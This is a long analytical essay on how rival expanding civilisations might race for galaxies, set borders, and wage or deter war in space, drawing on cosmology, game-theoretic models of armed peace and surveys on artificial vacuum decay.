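In the first few rounds, the next shell is so much larger than the rivals' territory that they burn everything they have. In each later round, they burn half a shell's worth and keep the rest. Shorter hops shrink the protected shell almost to nothing, but the total burnt levels off at half.

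If colonists can cross only about ten times the usual gap between galaxies in one hop, as Dai suggested, each hop covers roughly 100 million light-years and the outermost shell holds about 2%. If they can fly directly from home to every galaxy, that shell holds everything except the home galaxy. The last column also assumes that colonists can release the energy in their galaxies before the front moves on.

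### If the acceleration fades

All these dates assume that the expansion keeps accelerating. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, and their standard model, ΛCDM, assumes that dark energy's density never changes. Since 2024, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which has measured nearly 50 million galaxies and quasars, has produced evidence that dark energy may be weakening. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is very convinced by the result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data.

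The evidence that dark energy is changing has weakened as astronomers have revised their measurements of exploding stars, which they use to judge distances. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, trace its fall from 4.2 sigma to between 3.2 and 3.4. (Sigma measures how surprising the data would be if dark energy were constant, and physicists usually wait for 5 before they claim a discovery.) Lahav and Shah translate 3.2 sigma into odds of about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, and conclude that the case is "Not Proven". *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) also reports 3.2 sigma. In *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which combines DESI's data with new measurements of the early universe's afterglow, two of the three available samples of exploding stars give less than 3.

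Even if dark energy has weakened, its future remains uncertain. In the example Lahav and Shah plot, matter dominates the universe again in about 6 billion years and the expansion slows from then on. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (Tasinato, 2026) fits the DESI data with a different model, in which the acceleration ends between about 27 and 92 billion years from now. Tasinato describes this as an extrapolation that holds only if the model's law continues to apply.

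The limit on travel disappears if the acceleration ends for good, as *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) shows for one family of models. Groups would never permanently lose touch. In a universe dominated by matter, the distance a craft can cover on today's map eventually grows with the cube root of time, so the volume within reach grows in proportion to time. New galaxies would keep coming within reach at a steady rate, and Shulman's colonists would never reach a date when they could stop racing.

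But his argument about small handicaps would probably still hold. At a hundred times the present limit, a speed handicap of one in a trillion adds up to about 1.6 light-years. In the earlier example of two civilisations starting 10 light-years apart, the slower one would still get about 44% of the galaxies. Travelling a hundred times as far as the present limit would take about a million times as long as reaching it, and the last stars would have gone out long before then.

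Ord gives two reasons why even an unlimited universe might provide only finite resources. Most matter may decay before anyone arrives to use it. And however rare civilisations are, one that expands for long enough will eventually meet others on every side.

### Borders with other civilisations

Those meetings could also happen in an accelerating universe, long before anyone reaches the travel limit. In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors estimated that if we survive and expand, we might meet a "grabby" civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. A grabby civilisation expands quickly, visibly changes the space it holds and prevents new civilisations from arising there. Each would control between 100,000 and 10 million galaxies by the time it had neighbours on all sides. The estimate depends on our having appeared at a typical time for a civilisation.

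Ten million galaxies is only one in 2,000 of those within our travel limit. The frontier would therefore close much sooner than in an empty universe, but the neighbours could still reach each other for more than 100 billion years afterwards. Early closure would shorten the race but leave more time in which an armed peace could use up resources.

Olson works out where the border between two expanding civilisations would lie, assuming that they travel at the same speed, the first to reach a galaxy owns it, and nobody shares or fights. If both start at the same time, the border is a plane halfway between them. If one starts earlier, the border curves around the latecomer.

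A head start matters more as travel gets faster. Suppose we launch our first probes just as we see another civilisation beginning to expand 3 billion light-years away. It has already been expanding for as long as its light took to reach us. By Olson's formulas, if both sides travel at half the speed of light, we get 35% of the volume we could have had alone. At 90% of light speed we get 6%, and at 99% we get 0.6%. The absolute volume we get increases with speed until both sides travel at about three quarters of light speed. Beyond that it shrinks, because we lose more to the other civilisation's head start than we gain from the extra speed.

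Two visible rivals could enclose us completely, so that we would meet a rival's border in every direction before we reached the travel limit. If both are 3 billion light-years away and appear at right angles to each other in the sky, this happens at any speed above 76% of light speed, or above 29% if they are on opposite sides of us.

Borders like these bring back a problem that Assadi credits to Finnveden, which is that wasteful competition can start again each time civilisations meet. If civilisations begin at random places at the same time and expand equally fast, each ends up with between 15 and 16 neighbours on average. A civilisation that had eliminated wasteful competition among its own colonies might still need a separate agreement with every neighbour. Colonists at the border would have no unclaimed galaxies to race for, but they might want their neighbours' galaxies, especially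 if those were hard to defend.

A civilisation might not know about its neighbours in advance. If colonists travel at 99% of light speed, they have already covered 99% of the distance to us by the time the first light from their expansion arrives. Ord adds that a civilisation could hide by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity can no longer escape the region the civilisation will eventually settle. Two civilisations that did this would discover each other only when they collided. Shulman's colonists couldn't safely schedule the end of their race if other civilisations might already own the galaxies they expected to claim.

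Most of these border disputes would eventually end because the neighbours would lose causal contact. The largest galaxy clusters have a radius of about 10 million light-years. If territories were the size that Hanson and his co-authors estimated, roughly 2% to 10% of such clusters would straddle a border, as would a smaller share of galaxy groups like ours. Neighbours from different civilisations would stay in contact only within those clusters and groups.

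### Rushes inside settled space

The first race may also leave much unclaimed behind the front. In Hanson's model, racers pass over whole sites as well as slow-growing resources such as asteroids, and later colonists might race for what the first racers left. A rush for leftover sites within one galaxy would probably be short and waste little. At a tenth of light speed, probes cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in a million years, and stars lose hardly any of their mass as starlight in that time.

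A contest over the mass of the stars could use up much more. Feeding stars to black holes may release energy too slowly to help anyone keep up with the front, but colonists who have stopped moving have time to do it. They could use the energy to fight over other stars that were worth little to the first racers. If owning a site means owning everything in it, the owners would have to defend those stars. If the first probe to arrive claimed only what it could use, the rest would be open to a second race.

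The largest unclaimed stock might be matter that nobody yet knows how to use. Ord notes that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter. If colonists learned to use all of it after the galaxies had owners, they would have about 50 times as much matter as before. Burning a tenth of the new stock in a second race would waste about five times as much matter as was at stake in the first. Hanson rules this out in his model by assuming that technology never improves. Much of the dark matter surrounds galaxies that would already have owners, but the gas between them might belong to nobody. Anyone who wanted that gas would have to hurry, because any of it not bound to a group of galaxies becomes eight times thinner each time cosmic expansion doubles distances.

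Expansion also sets a deadline for moving matter from one group to another. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), the paper that proposed waiting for the universe to cool, Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic calculate that a civilisation that gathered all the matter in its reachable volume would have 35% of it left after using the rest to move it. If it had colonised that volume at light speed, it would have only 7.7% left.

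A civilisation alone in the universe might accept such losses, so rivalry doesn't account for all of them. Under the square law for black holes, 7.7% of the mass of billions of galaxies would be worth far more in one place than all of it would be in separate galaxies. But if several owners wanted the same matter, each would have a reason to start gathering it before the others. That rush could begin after every galaxy had an owner, and it would have to finish before the groups lost contact with each other.

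## Can settled territory be held cheaply?

Neighbouring owners may stay within reach of one another for tens of billions of years after the last site is claimed. If each can hold its territory using few resources, most of the waste ends when the race to claim sites does, as Shulman hoped. Hanson assumed in 2008 that an invader would rarely gain more from an occupied site than it used up in seizing it. Wiblin reached the same conclusion about galaxies, but his talk retells an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, so the talk and the essay count as one argument. Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows enough to be confident.

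### How large an advantage defence needs

Defence dominance means that whoever holds a system first can keep it with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to take it. Suppose an attacker has to spend *q* times as much as the defender to win. If the system is worth *V*, attacking it stops being worthwhile once the defender has spent *V*/*q*. That is 1% of the system's value if *q* = 100, 20% if *q* = 5, and half if *q* = 2. A modest defensive advantage could therefore prevent war while still requiring defenders to spend much of their territory's value on deterrence.

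This assumes that attackers want a profit from the one system they attack. A fleet that can go on to attack other systems stands to gain more, so the first system needs stronger defences than its own value suggests. Locusts don't weigh profit, so a defender needs 1/*q* of whatever resources they can use to attack. Locusts with ten times the resources therefore require ten times the defences.

An attacker that can't capture a system might still be able to destroy it from far away. The attacker would gain no resources, but some neighbours might want to do it anyway. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering and has a neighbour that causes a great deal of it. The first would want to deprive the second of resources even if it gained none itself.

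### The cost of arriving

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and an equally strong Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each side commands the energy of its whole galaxy and has reached the limits of technology. Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, considers attacks by lasers, fast projectiles and invasion ships, and finds that a prepared defender has the advantage against all three.

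Invasion ships do worst because they have to stop. The launching side can push them up to speed with equipment that stays at home, but nobody at the destination will help them brake, so they must carry fuel for that. If a ship has to shed a speed *v* and its exhaust leaves at speed *u*, its mass before braking divided by its mass afterwards is

((1 + *v*/*c*) / (1 − *v*/*c*))^(*c*/2*u*).

| Speed to shed | Light as exhaust (a perfect photon rocket) | Exhaust at half light speed | Exhaust at a tenth of light speed |
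|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 1.7 | 3 | 243 |
| 0.9*c* | 4.4 | 19 | 2.5 million |
| 0.99*c* | 14 | 199 | 310 billion |

The attacker also has to accelerate the braking fuel. With a perfect photon rocket and perfect conversion of matter into launch energy, landing one kilogram takes 1/(1 − *v*/*c*) kilograms of matter at home. That is 100 kilograms at 0.99*c*, 10 at 0.9*c* and 2 at 0.5*c*.

The penalty therefore comes mostly from hurrying, and after settlement an invader may have no need to hurry. At half light speed, the trip from Andromeda takes 5 million years instead of the 2.5 million it takes at nearly light speed, and half the matter the invader set aside arrives. It could avoid using braking fuel altogether with a magnetic sail, which slows a ship by dragging on the thin gas in space.

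The penalty also matters little for small payloads. Landing one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram probes after a trip at 0.99*c* takes three kilograms of matter, a negligible fraction of a galaxy's mass. The penalty becomes prohibitive only if the invader has to bring a very large force. An invader from Andromeda would have to use up the entire galaxy to land a force with 1% of its mass after a trip at that speed.

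The better argument against invasion is that braking is easy to detect. A braking rocket points its exhaust towards the defenders, and a magnetic sail gives off radio waves. According to figures in Centauri Dreams' *Our View of a Decelerating Magsail*, a six-kilometre antenna could detect a magnetic sail 400 light-years away as it slowed from a tenth of light speed, and an antimatter photon rocket 2,000 light-years away. If the range grows in proportion to the antenna's width, an antenna 1,500 kilometres wide could detect the sail from the other side of the Milky Way.

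The ship then lands among people who have had millions of years to build industry there. Gwern, in *colder war*, quotes a character in the novel *Ender's Shadow* who says that interstellar invaders have no supply lines to protect but must bring everything with them, because they can't live off the land until they have won. That is less of a problem for a self-replicating probe, which can get its raw material from an asteroid. Millidge expects invaders to be probes of this kind, arriving after a long bombardment and looking for neglected places to multiply. If a 30-gram probe doubled its mass every year, it would grow to about 33 million tonnes in 40 years. The defenders would have to notice it well before then, which means watching every object it could use as raw material.

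### Beams across two million light-years

A laser gives no warning, because the first light that arrives is the attack. Millidge supposes that the stars of a galaxy could together deliver 10³⁵ watts to a spot a few hundred kilometres across in the galaxy next door. That would blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge writes ten microseconds, but his own figures give the longer time.)

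He also says, wrongly, that laser arrays thousands of kilometres wide would be enough. Every beam spreads as it travels, so light of wavelength *λ* from an array of width *D* covers a spot with a radius of about 1.22*λL*/*D* at distance *L*. The table gives results for one-micron light crossing 2.5 million light-years. The last column shows the result if many arrays of the same width share the full output of a Sun-like star and aim at the same place. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

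| Width of each array | Radius of the spot | Brightness compared with sunlight on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | 190 AU | 1/9,000 |
| 3,000 kilometres | 10 million kilometres | 1,000 times |
| 1 AU | 190 kilometres | 2 trillion times |

A spot with a radius of 300 kilometres therefore needs an array about 0.6 AU wide. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, raises the problem of beam spread but gives a required width at least a thousand times larger. A civilisation that has surrounded its stars with collectors has room for a 0.6 AU array, provided it can keep the parts in phase to within a fraction of a wavelength. Even the 3,000-kilometre arrays would burn anything in the open. Accounting for beam spread therefore changes Millidge's engineering but still leaves the attacker with a usable weapon.

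The age of the attacker's information protects the defender. Gunners in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam needs another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict where a star will be by then, but a habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second soon after the light they see left it will be about 1,000 AU from where they expect it. The circle they would have to search has almost 3 × 10¹⁷ times the area of a beam spot with a radius of 300 kilometres. At a thousand shots per second, Millidge's upper figure, covering it would take nearly 9 million years.

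Millidge's defender therefore takes its stars apart and spreads the hydrogen among billions upon billions of habitats on shifting orbits. Millidge compares attacking these habitats to punching holes in fog, and says that covering all the space they might occupy would take far too much energy.

Whether a beam could destroy all the droplets depends on how thick their walls are. A beam hits everything in its path, so the attacker has to sweep only the area of the galaxy's face. Boiling away a layer of rock about four centimetres thick takes roughly a billion joules per square metre. Doing so across the whole disc of the Milky Way would take the energy six million Suns emit in their lifetimes, less than a ten-thousandth of what a galaxy of 100 billion such stars will emit. At 10³⁵ watts, the sweep would last about 220 million years. With four metres of rock, it would take a hundred times longer,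 which is more than the present age of the universe. The fog therefore works as a defence, but its droplets need thick walls as well as unpredictable orbits.

### Projectiles that can steer

Projectiles can correct their aim on the way. Millidge imagines attackers launching trillions of them at 90% of light speed or more, each with sensors and a small engine, so that they can pick out habitats as they approach. One gram at 90% of light speed carries as much energy as 28,000 tonnes of TNT, so the projectiles need no explosives.

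The defender only has to push the projectile off course, not absorb that energy. Suppose the defender first sees the projectile from a light-hour away, approaching at 0.9*c*. By the time that light arrives, the projectile is only six light-minutes away. A laser fired at once meets it about three light-minutes out, three and a half minutes before impact. To make it miss by 100 kilometres, the laser has to give it a sideways speed of about 480 metres per second. Even with light pressure alone, this takes about three millionths of the energy the attacker put into the projectile. A defender that wasted 99% of its light would still use less than a thousandth as much energy as the attacker.

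By this measure, *q* is enormous, but the comparison assumes that the defender sees and hits the projectile, and that the projectile doesn't steer back on course. Chemical rockets can already change a craft's speed by several kilometres per second, so the laser would have to blind the projectile or wreck its engine as well as push it. Attackers can also break one projectile into many or surround it with decoys. A million-tonne projectile could be split into a trillion one-gram fragments, each with the energy of a large atomic bomb. The defender would need little extra energy to push them all aside, but it would have to find and track a trillion objects in a few minutes. But fragments that small probably couldn't steer, so they would threaten fixed targets more than moving ones.

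It is uncertain how soon defenders could spot a projectile. Millidge describes attackers keeping their projectiles cold and dark, and defenders spreading sensors and clouds of dust far outside the galaxy. He thinks the defenders would probably win this contest. Heating by interstellar gas would help them somewhat, since Sandberg's figures imply that a metre-wide block travelling at 0.99*c* would glow once it entered the galaxy. A thin rod would stay cooler and be harder to see.

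### Neighbours inside one galaxy

Most of the defender's advantages described so far depend on distance. If defenders see a launch, the time they have to respond is the projectile's travel time minus light's.

| Projectile's speed | Warning of a launch from Andromeda | Warning of a launch from a star 10 light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 278,000 years | 13 months |
| 0.99*c* | 25,000 years | 5 weeks |
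| 0.999*c* | 2,500 years | 4 days |

Gwern describes interstellar wars in which solar systems don't see incoming ships until it is too late. Defenders with five weeks of warning are slightly better off, provided they are watching every nearby star and have their lasers ready. If they miss the launch of a projectile traveling at 0.99*c*, and the first light they see from it left when it was a light-hour away, they have 36 seconds before it arrives.

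Lasers also become far more dangerous. Between stars 10 light-years apart, the attacker's information is 20 years old when the beam arrives. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second would be only about 630,000 kilometres from its expected position. A beam wide enough to cover every position within that distance, powered by the output of one Sun-like star, would still be more than 200,000 times as bright as sunlight on Earth.

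To be reasonably safe, the habitat would have to make its position so uncertain that a beam covering everywhere it might be would be no brighter than sunlight on Mercury. That takes a random velocity change of about 150 metres per second every 20 years. Each change is easy, but over a billion years they add up to 25 times the speed of light, and no rocket could carry enough fuel for that. The habitats would have to push against one another or sail on starlight. Against an attacker in Andromeda, changes of one metre per second every 5 million years would be enough, and these add up to 200 metres per second over the same period.

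Millidge concedes that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring solar systems, or between factions that share a galaxy, though he still gives the defender a small advantage. If "small" means a *q* of about 2, staying safe takes half of all resources. His essay therefore supports the claim that defence takes few resources between galaxies, but not between stars.

Sandberg likewise thinks the answer varies with scale. Everything in Earth orbit is close together and vulnerable to lasers, missiles and debris. Targets on another planet have months to dodge a missile. He finds the answer very unclear between stars, since better engines might make neighbouring systems easy to reach. He expects peace on the largest scales, because cosmic expansion carries the parties apart.

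The expansion of the universe eventually leaves each owner with only the rivals in its own group of galaxies, so the smaller scales matter more as time passes. The war in Millidge's essay is between the Milky Way and Andromeda, but once those galaxies have merged, the two sides will face each other at the distances where he thinks the defender's advantage is small.

Earth orbit is the one place in space where people can already compare real weapons with real defences, and they still disagree about which has the advantage. In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, Townsend says that states commonly believe attack has the advantage in orbit. He considers this a misperception that pushes them into avoidable arms races. If the balance is hard to judge for satellites whose orbits and weaknesses engineers know well, estimates for machines that nobody has designed should have wide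 margins of error.

### Structures that cannot dodge

A defender who survives by scattering has to give up things that work best in one place. The most efficient way to use a star or a large black hole may be to build around it, but the path of such an object is predictable for millions of years. Millidge accepts that these structures would be easy targets, and that a scattered civilisation would have less energy and think more slowly. Thought would slow because messages take longer to travel between the parts of a mind spread over great distances.

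The loss could be large if fear of attack drove a civilisation away from its black holes and left it fusing hydrogen in scattered habitats. Fusing hydrogen releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy. Feeding matter to a black hole releases 5.7% by Ord's figure, and Sandberg puts the maximum at almost 40% for a hole that spins rapidly. By Ord's figure, the civilisation would lose 88% of the energy it could have had, even if no attack ever came. This loss counts towards the standing cost, *s*, as weapons do.

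Millidge proposes building energy collectors around the black hole, beaming the energy to mobile habitats away from it, and treating the collectors as expendable. An attack would then destroy equipment but not people, and a laser that hit the hole would only make it grow a little. This would save most of the 88% if a collector usually produced much more energy before it was destroyed than it took to build, which might not be the case under constant bombardment. Gathering a galaxy's mass into one giant black hole to absorb entropy has a similar weakness, because the hole is safe but the machines that use it have to stay nearby.

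A site may be defensible with few resources only some time after it is first claimed. Millidge's prepared defender has had a long time to dismantle its stars and disperse, whereas a new colony still depends on one or two fixed sites and may have no sensors beyond them. He expects short wars early in a galaxy's settlement, when rivals arrive at about the same time, and thinks a young civilisation could lose everything to a first strike.

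### Where the 80% comes from

The commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave defence about an 80% chance and from that inferred the 20% loss from unchecked locusts. When asked why, the commenter wrote that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can protect what is there with a small fraction of its value. The commenter also named a major counterargument, that the most efficient structures might be easy to attack because they can't change course fast enough. Defence would then require a large sacrifice, since defenders would have to do without those structures. The estimate covers only attackers who want to use what they take. The commenter excluded vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space itself that would destroy everything it reached, because it gains nobody any resources.

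These considerations are sensible, but the 80% figure doesn't follow from them. The commenter gave no calculation and no value for *q*, and didn't say whether the estimate was for neighbouring galaxies or neighbouring stars. Someone could reasonably estimate 95% for galaxies and 50% for stars.

The step from 80% to a 20% loss makes further assumptions. The expected loss is

0.8 × (loss if defence dominates) + 0.2 × (loss if it doesn't).

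The expected loss is 20% if locusts take nothing in the first case and everything in the second, or if guarding against them uses up 10% in the first case and they destroy 60% in the second. Both calculations assume that locusts will appear. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected loss falls to about 2%.

A better estimate would start by simulating a war between two equal sides at distances of 10 light-years, 1,000 light-years and 2.5 million light-years. For each distance, the simulation would estimate *q* by finding the least resources an attacker needs to capture a defended system. Its inputs would include how far away a defender can see a cold projectile, how many decoys an attacker can launch with each real projectile, how long a laser takes to disable a projectile, how fast a landed probe grows, and how much energy defenders forgo by scattering. If *q* were above 100 even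 between neighbouring stars, and scattering lost defenders little energy, then 80% would be too low. If *q* were near 2, defenders would usually win, but they would have to devote half of their resources to defence to be safe.

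## What an armed peace would still cost

Even if defence is strong enough that nobody attacks, the owners may still use up some of their resources deterring their neighbours. States on Earth have the same problem because no higher government punishes aggressors, and political scientists have modelled how much states would spend on arms as a result.

### Enough arms to deter

In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), Robert Powell models two states that repeatedly divide their resources between military power and the things they actually want, and then decide whether to attack. Powell shows that under certain conditions neither ever attacks. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon adds that arms also help states get their way in disputes. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend Fearon's model to cover war as well as peace in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of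 Anarchy* (2024). In their version, the winner of a war takes the loser's territory and never needs arms again, whereas states at peace must keep spending resources on them.

A simplified version of this model gives some numbers. Two equal owners have the same income in every period, where a period is the time one of them can spend arming before the other responds. In peacetime, each spends a share *a* of its income on arms. An attacker needs *q* times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning, so if it puts its whole income for one period into arms, it wins with probability 1/(1 + *qa*). The winner gets both incomes for ever and disarms, and the loser gets nothing. If the owners care about the distant future as much as the present, one period's income hardly matters to them, and peace holds as long as

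1 − *a* ≥ 2/(1 + *qa*).

The left side is what an owner keeps in each period of peace, and the right side is what it would have on average after attacking. The table gives the smallest arms share that maintains peace, both for these fully patient owners and for owners who value each period 20% less than the one before.

| Defender's advantage (*q*) | Arms share, fully patient owners | Arms share, less patient owners |
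|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 13% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | no peace possible | 20% |

When defence is very strong, fully patient owners spend about 1/*q* of their income on arms, and this share falls towards zero as *q* grows. At lower values of *q*, the share rises much faster as *q* falls, because heavy spending on arms also makes peace less worth keeping. Fully patient owners with a *q* of just over 5.8 spend 41% of their income on arms. Below that, no amount of spending keeps the peace. The model therefore predicts war between neighbouring stars, where *q* might be only about 2.

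Peace takes more resources to maintain when civilisations are patient, because an attacker who wins the war keeps the gains for ever and has nobody left to retaliate. Patience often has the opposite effect among people who deal with each other repeatedly, helping them cooperate because they have more to lose from retaliation. Civilisations that plan for billions of years would presumably be patient.

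Owners would be less tempted to attack if war destroyed much of what they were fighting over. If it destroyed a fifth of everything, the fully patient owners' arms shares would fall to those in the last column. If it destroyed half, the winner would end up no richer than before, so an owner would have no reason to attack even an undefended neighbour. Bressler and colleagues call a war Pyrrhic when peace is better than even a certain victory.

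They also argue that an expensive peace can be worse than a quick war. In the example with 41% of income going to arms, a war that destroyed a quarter of everything and left a single owner would preserve 75% of the total, compared with 59% under the armed peace. In Japan, more than a century of civil war ended when three successive warlords found ways to conquer and hold large territories, and a long peace followed. Bressler and colleagues would still prefer states to unite voluntarily. They also warn that leaders have often overestimated how well an attack would work, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. The same mistake would waste income in peacetime. If *q* were really 100 but both owners believed it was 10, each would spend 13% of its income on arms instead of 1%.

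The table may overstate the defences distant neighbours need, because it assumes that the attacker arms for a whole period before the defender reacts. News of a build-up in Andromeda takes 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, but an attack takes at least as long. If the defenders see the build-up begin, they have at least as much time to arm as the attackers had before launching. When both sides can mobilise everything they have, any defensive advantage is enough to deter a war for profit. The owners could then rely on telescopes and the ability to build weapons quickly in peacetime, unless a neighbour could arm in secret.

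### Arms as bargaining power

Neighbours with safe borders might still have disputes, for example about who may collect the gas between their galaxies, and in Fearon's model, arms can influence the outcome. If each side's share of the disputed resources equals its share of the arms, as in Wei Dai's game about the second galaxy, each side spends a quarter of what is in dispute on arms. If the gas is worth 8% of one owner's income, each owner therefore spends 2%, whatever the value of *q*. That is twice what deterrence requires when *q* is 100, but the same weapons can serve both purposes, so the total is still 2%.

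Both sides would gain by spending less, and they could safely agree to cut back to the level that still deters an attack. They might not need an agreement if neither side's weapons worked against the other. A fleet that can't take a galaxy or do it much damage gives its owner little to bargain with, but a weapon that can destroy the galaxy could give its owner real bargaining power.

### A threat that nobody carries out

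Dai describes another game, in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win. A would rather win but would be fairly content if B did. B cares only about winning.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and has a button. Pressing it gives A a 60% chance of winning and leaves a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which lets B win, or pass the button to B, who then has the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

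A's best move depends on what B will do on its turn. B will press, because pressing is worth 1.8 to it (60% of 3), while passing is worth 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing. If A passes, it can therefore expect only 1.2 (60% of 2). It can expect 1.8 if it presses first and gets 2 if it surrenders, so A surrenders.

Nobody presses the button and nothing burns, so this threat adds nothing to the standing cost, *s*, but it does change who wins. If neither player had a button, the even chance would be worth 2.5 to A and 1.5 to B. The button lowers A's result to 2 and raises B's to 3, so B's values displace A's.

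B wins because it doesn't care whether A wins or everything is destroyed. A can't copy that strategy without giving up its concern for what happens if it loses, which is why Dai uses the game against the strategy-stealing assumption. B would lose this advantage if it valued A's victory at 0.7 instead of zero. It would then do better to pass on its turn (1.85 against 1.8), and A, knowing this, would pass too, returning them to an even chance. Over a long peace, selection could therefore favour civilisations that care less about what happens when others win, even if nobody carries out a threat.

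A small change in A's values would make the threat wasteful. If A valued B's victory at 1.7 instead of 2, it would press the button at once, with a 40% chance that both lose everything. If half the civilisations in A's position valued it at 2 and half at 1.7, an average of a fifth of what was at stake would be destroyed. Civilisations that expected such threats might also spend resources on hiding or on buttons of their own, which would belong in *s*.

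### Weapons that only destroy

Greenblatt, arguing against Dai, thought that rivals who care about long-run resources are mostly dividing a fixed total. He named vacuum decay as an exception. Empty space is the state that quantum fields settle into when undisturbed. Physicists don't know whether this is the lowest-energy state or a metastable one, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If it is metastable and the fields in one tiny region were pushed over the rim, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would form and grow at nearly the speed of light, destroying every atom it reached. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that this may happen naturally 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, but still not for a very long time.

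A civilisation that could trigger the decay would have a button like the one in Dai's game. Its neighbours would get almost no warning, and neither thick walls nor unpredictable orbits would protect them. The decay would also destroy the civilisation's own territory, so it would be useless for conquest, but the civilisation could still threaten to trigger it. A civilisation like the one Sandberg imagined, which cares only about preventing suffering, might even want to do so.

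Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who gave defence an 80% chance also guessed, based on the best-informed people they had heard from, that there is about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could do something like this. The physicists who answered a survey were more doubtful on the whole. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) identified 105 suitable researchers and got answers from 20. The average estimate of the chance that our vacuum is metastable was 45.6%, but seven respondents put it between 70% and 95%, seven put it at 10% or less, and six chose 50%, often to indicate that nobody can know.

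The survey also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 respondents said there was no chance, and five put the chance between 90% and 100%. Some of the doubters argued that the early universe was so hot that anything able to trigger the decay would have done so already. The five thought that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do whatever the laws of physics allow. Multiplying 45.6% by the quarter of respondents who were nearly sure it could be done gives about 11%, far below the commenter's 40%. But the sample is small, and Stone and colleagues suspect some respondents may have given low answers to avoid adding to public alarm about particle colliders.

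The obstacle to triggering the decay may be precision rather than energy. *Destroying the universe* calculates that triggering it through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would take less than a kilojoule, about enough to lift a person by a metre. But all of that energy would have to go into a precise arrangement of Higgs particles in an extremely small space, and the essay concludes that even very advanced technology probably couldn't do this. If someone does find a way, limiting how much energy each colony owns might not prevent it from getting the weapon.

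### More colonies, more chances

Jordan Stone, the survey's first author, argues elsewhere that a large interstellar civilisation would almost certainly destroy itself if weapons like this are possible. Let *r* be the chance that one colony triggers a disaster in a given century, by accident or on purpose. If *n* colonies act independently, the chance that none of them has done so after *t* centuries is

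(1 − *r*)^(*nt*).

For any fixed *r* above zero, this falls towards zero as colonies and centuries accumulate. Keeping the total risk over a billion years to 1% in a galaxy with 100 billion colonies would require an *r* of about 10⁻²⁰. Stone thinks the most likely motive for a deliberate attack would be to end suffering on a galactic scale.

Ord answered with a simple model in which settling more planets helps at first. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle any planet that destroyed only its own civilisation. The chance of civilisation ending everywhere in a given century is about 10% with one planet and falls to about seven in a million with six. After that, extra planets add more danger than protection, and with a million planets the chance is 63%.

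Stone's conclusion depends on the colonies being independent and on *r* staying above some fixed level. If no such weapon can exist, *r* is zero. Colonies that share the same values or run on the same design might all avoid the dangerous experiment, which Stone considers one of the strongest reasons to worry less. If *r* fell quickly enough over time, the total risk could stay small forever. A bubble can't outrun light, so once groups of galaxies have lost contact, a disaster in one can't reach the others.

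Some of this danger does not come from rivalry, since a civilisation with no rivals could also have a fatal accident in one of its many colonies. The risk belongs in *s* only where rivalry increases it, for example when colonies threaten one another or refuse to let inspectors in because they fear spies.

### The price of haste

Insecure owners may also use up their resources too soon. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant, so a joule erases twice as many bits at half the temperature. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that the universe's background radiation will cool from about 3 degrees above absolute zero to its final temperature in roughly 1.4 trillion years. This cooling produces their claimed 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting. On their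 argument, a stored joule can erase twice as many bits each time the universe doubles in size, which will eventually take about 12 billion years.

They assume the civilisation can hold its territory while it waits, and accept that their hypothesis fails if it can't. They also note that it is rational to value future goods less in a dangerous environment. But the gain they claim is so large that some owners should wait despite considerable danger. Suppose an owner has a 1% chance of losing its whole stock in every billion years. Over 12 billion years, it has about an 11% chance of losing everything, but the stock doubles in value if it survives. Waiting is therefore the better bet, both for this doubling and for each later one.

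An owner that kept taking this bet would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of still having its stock after 1.4 trillion years. If it cared only about the average result, it would still wait, because the factor of 10³⁰ easily outweighs those odds. If it wanted a good chance of achieving anything, it would use much of its stock early. If the danger came only from other groups of galaxies, it would end sooner, after about 150 billion years, and the owner would have a 22% chance of surviving until then.

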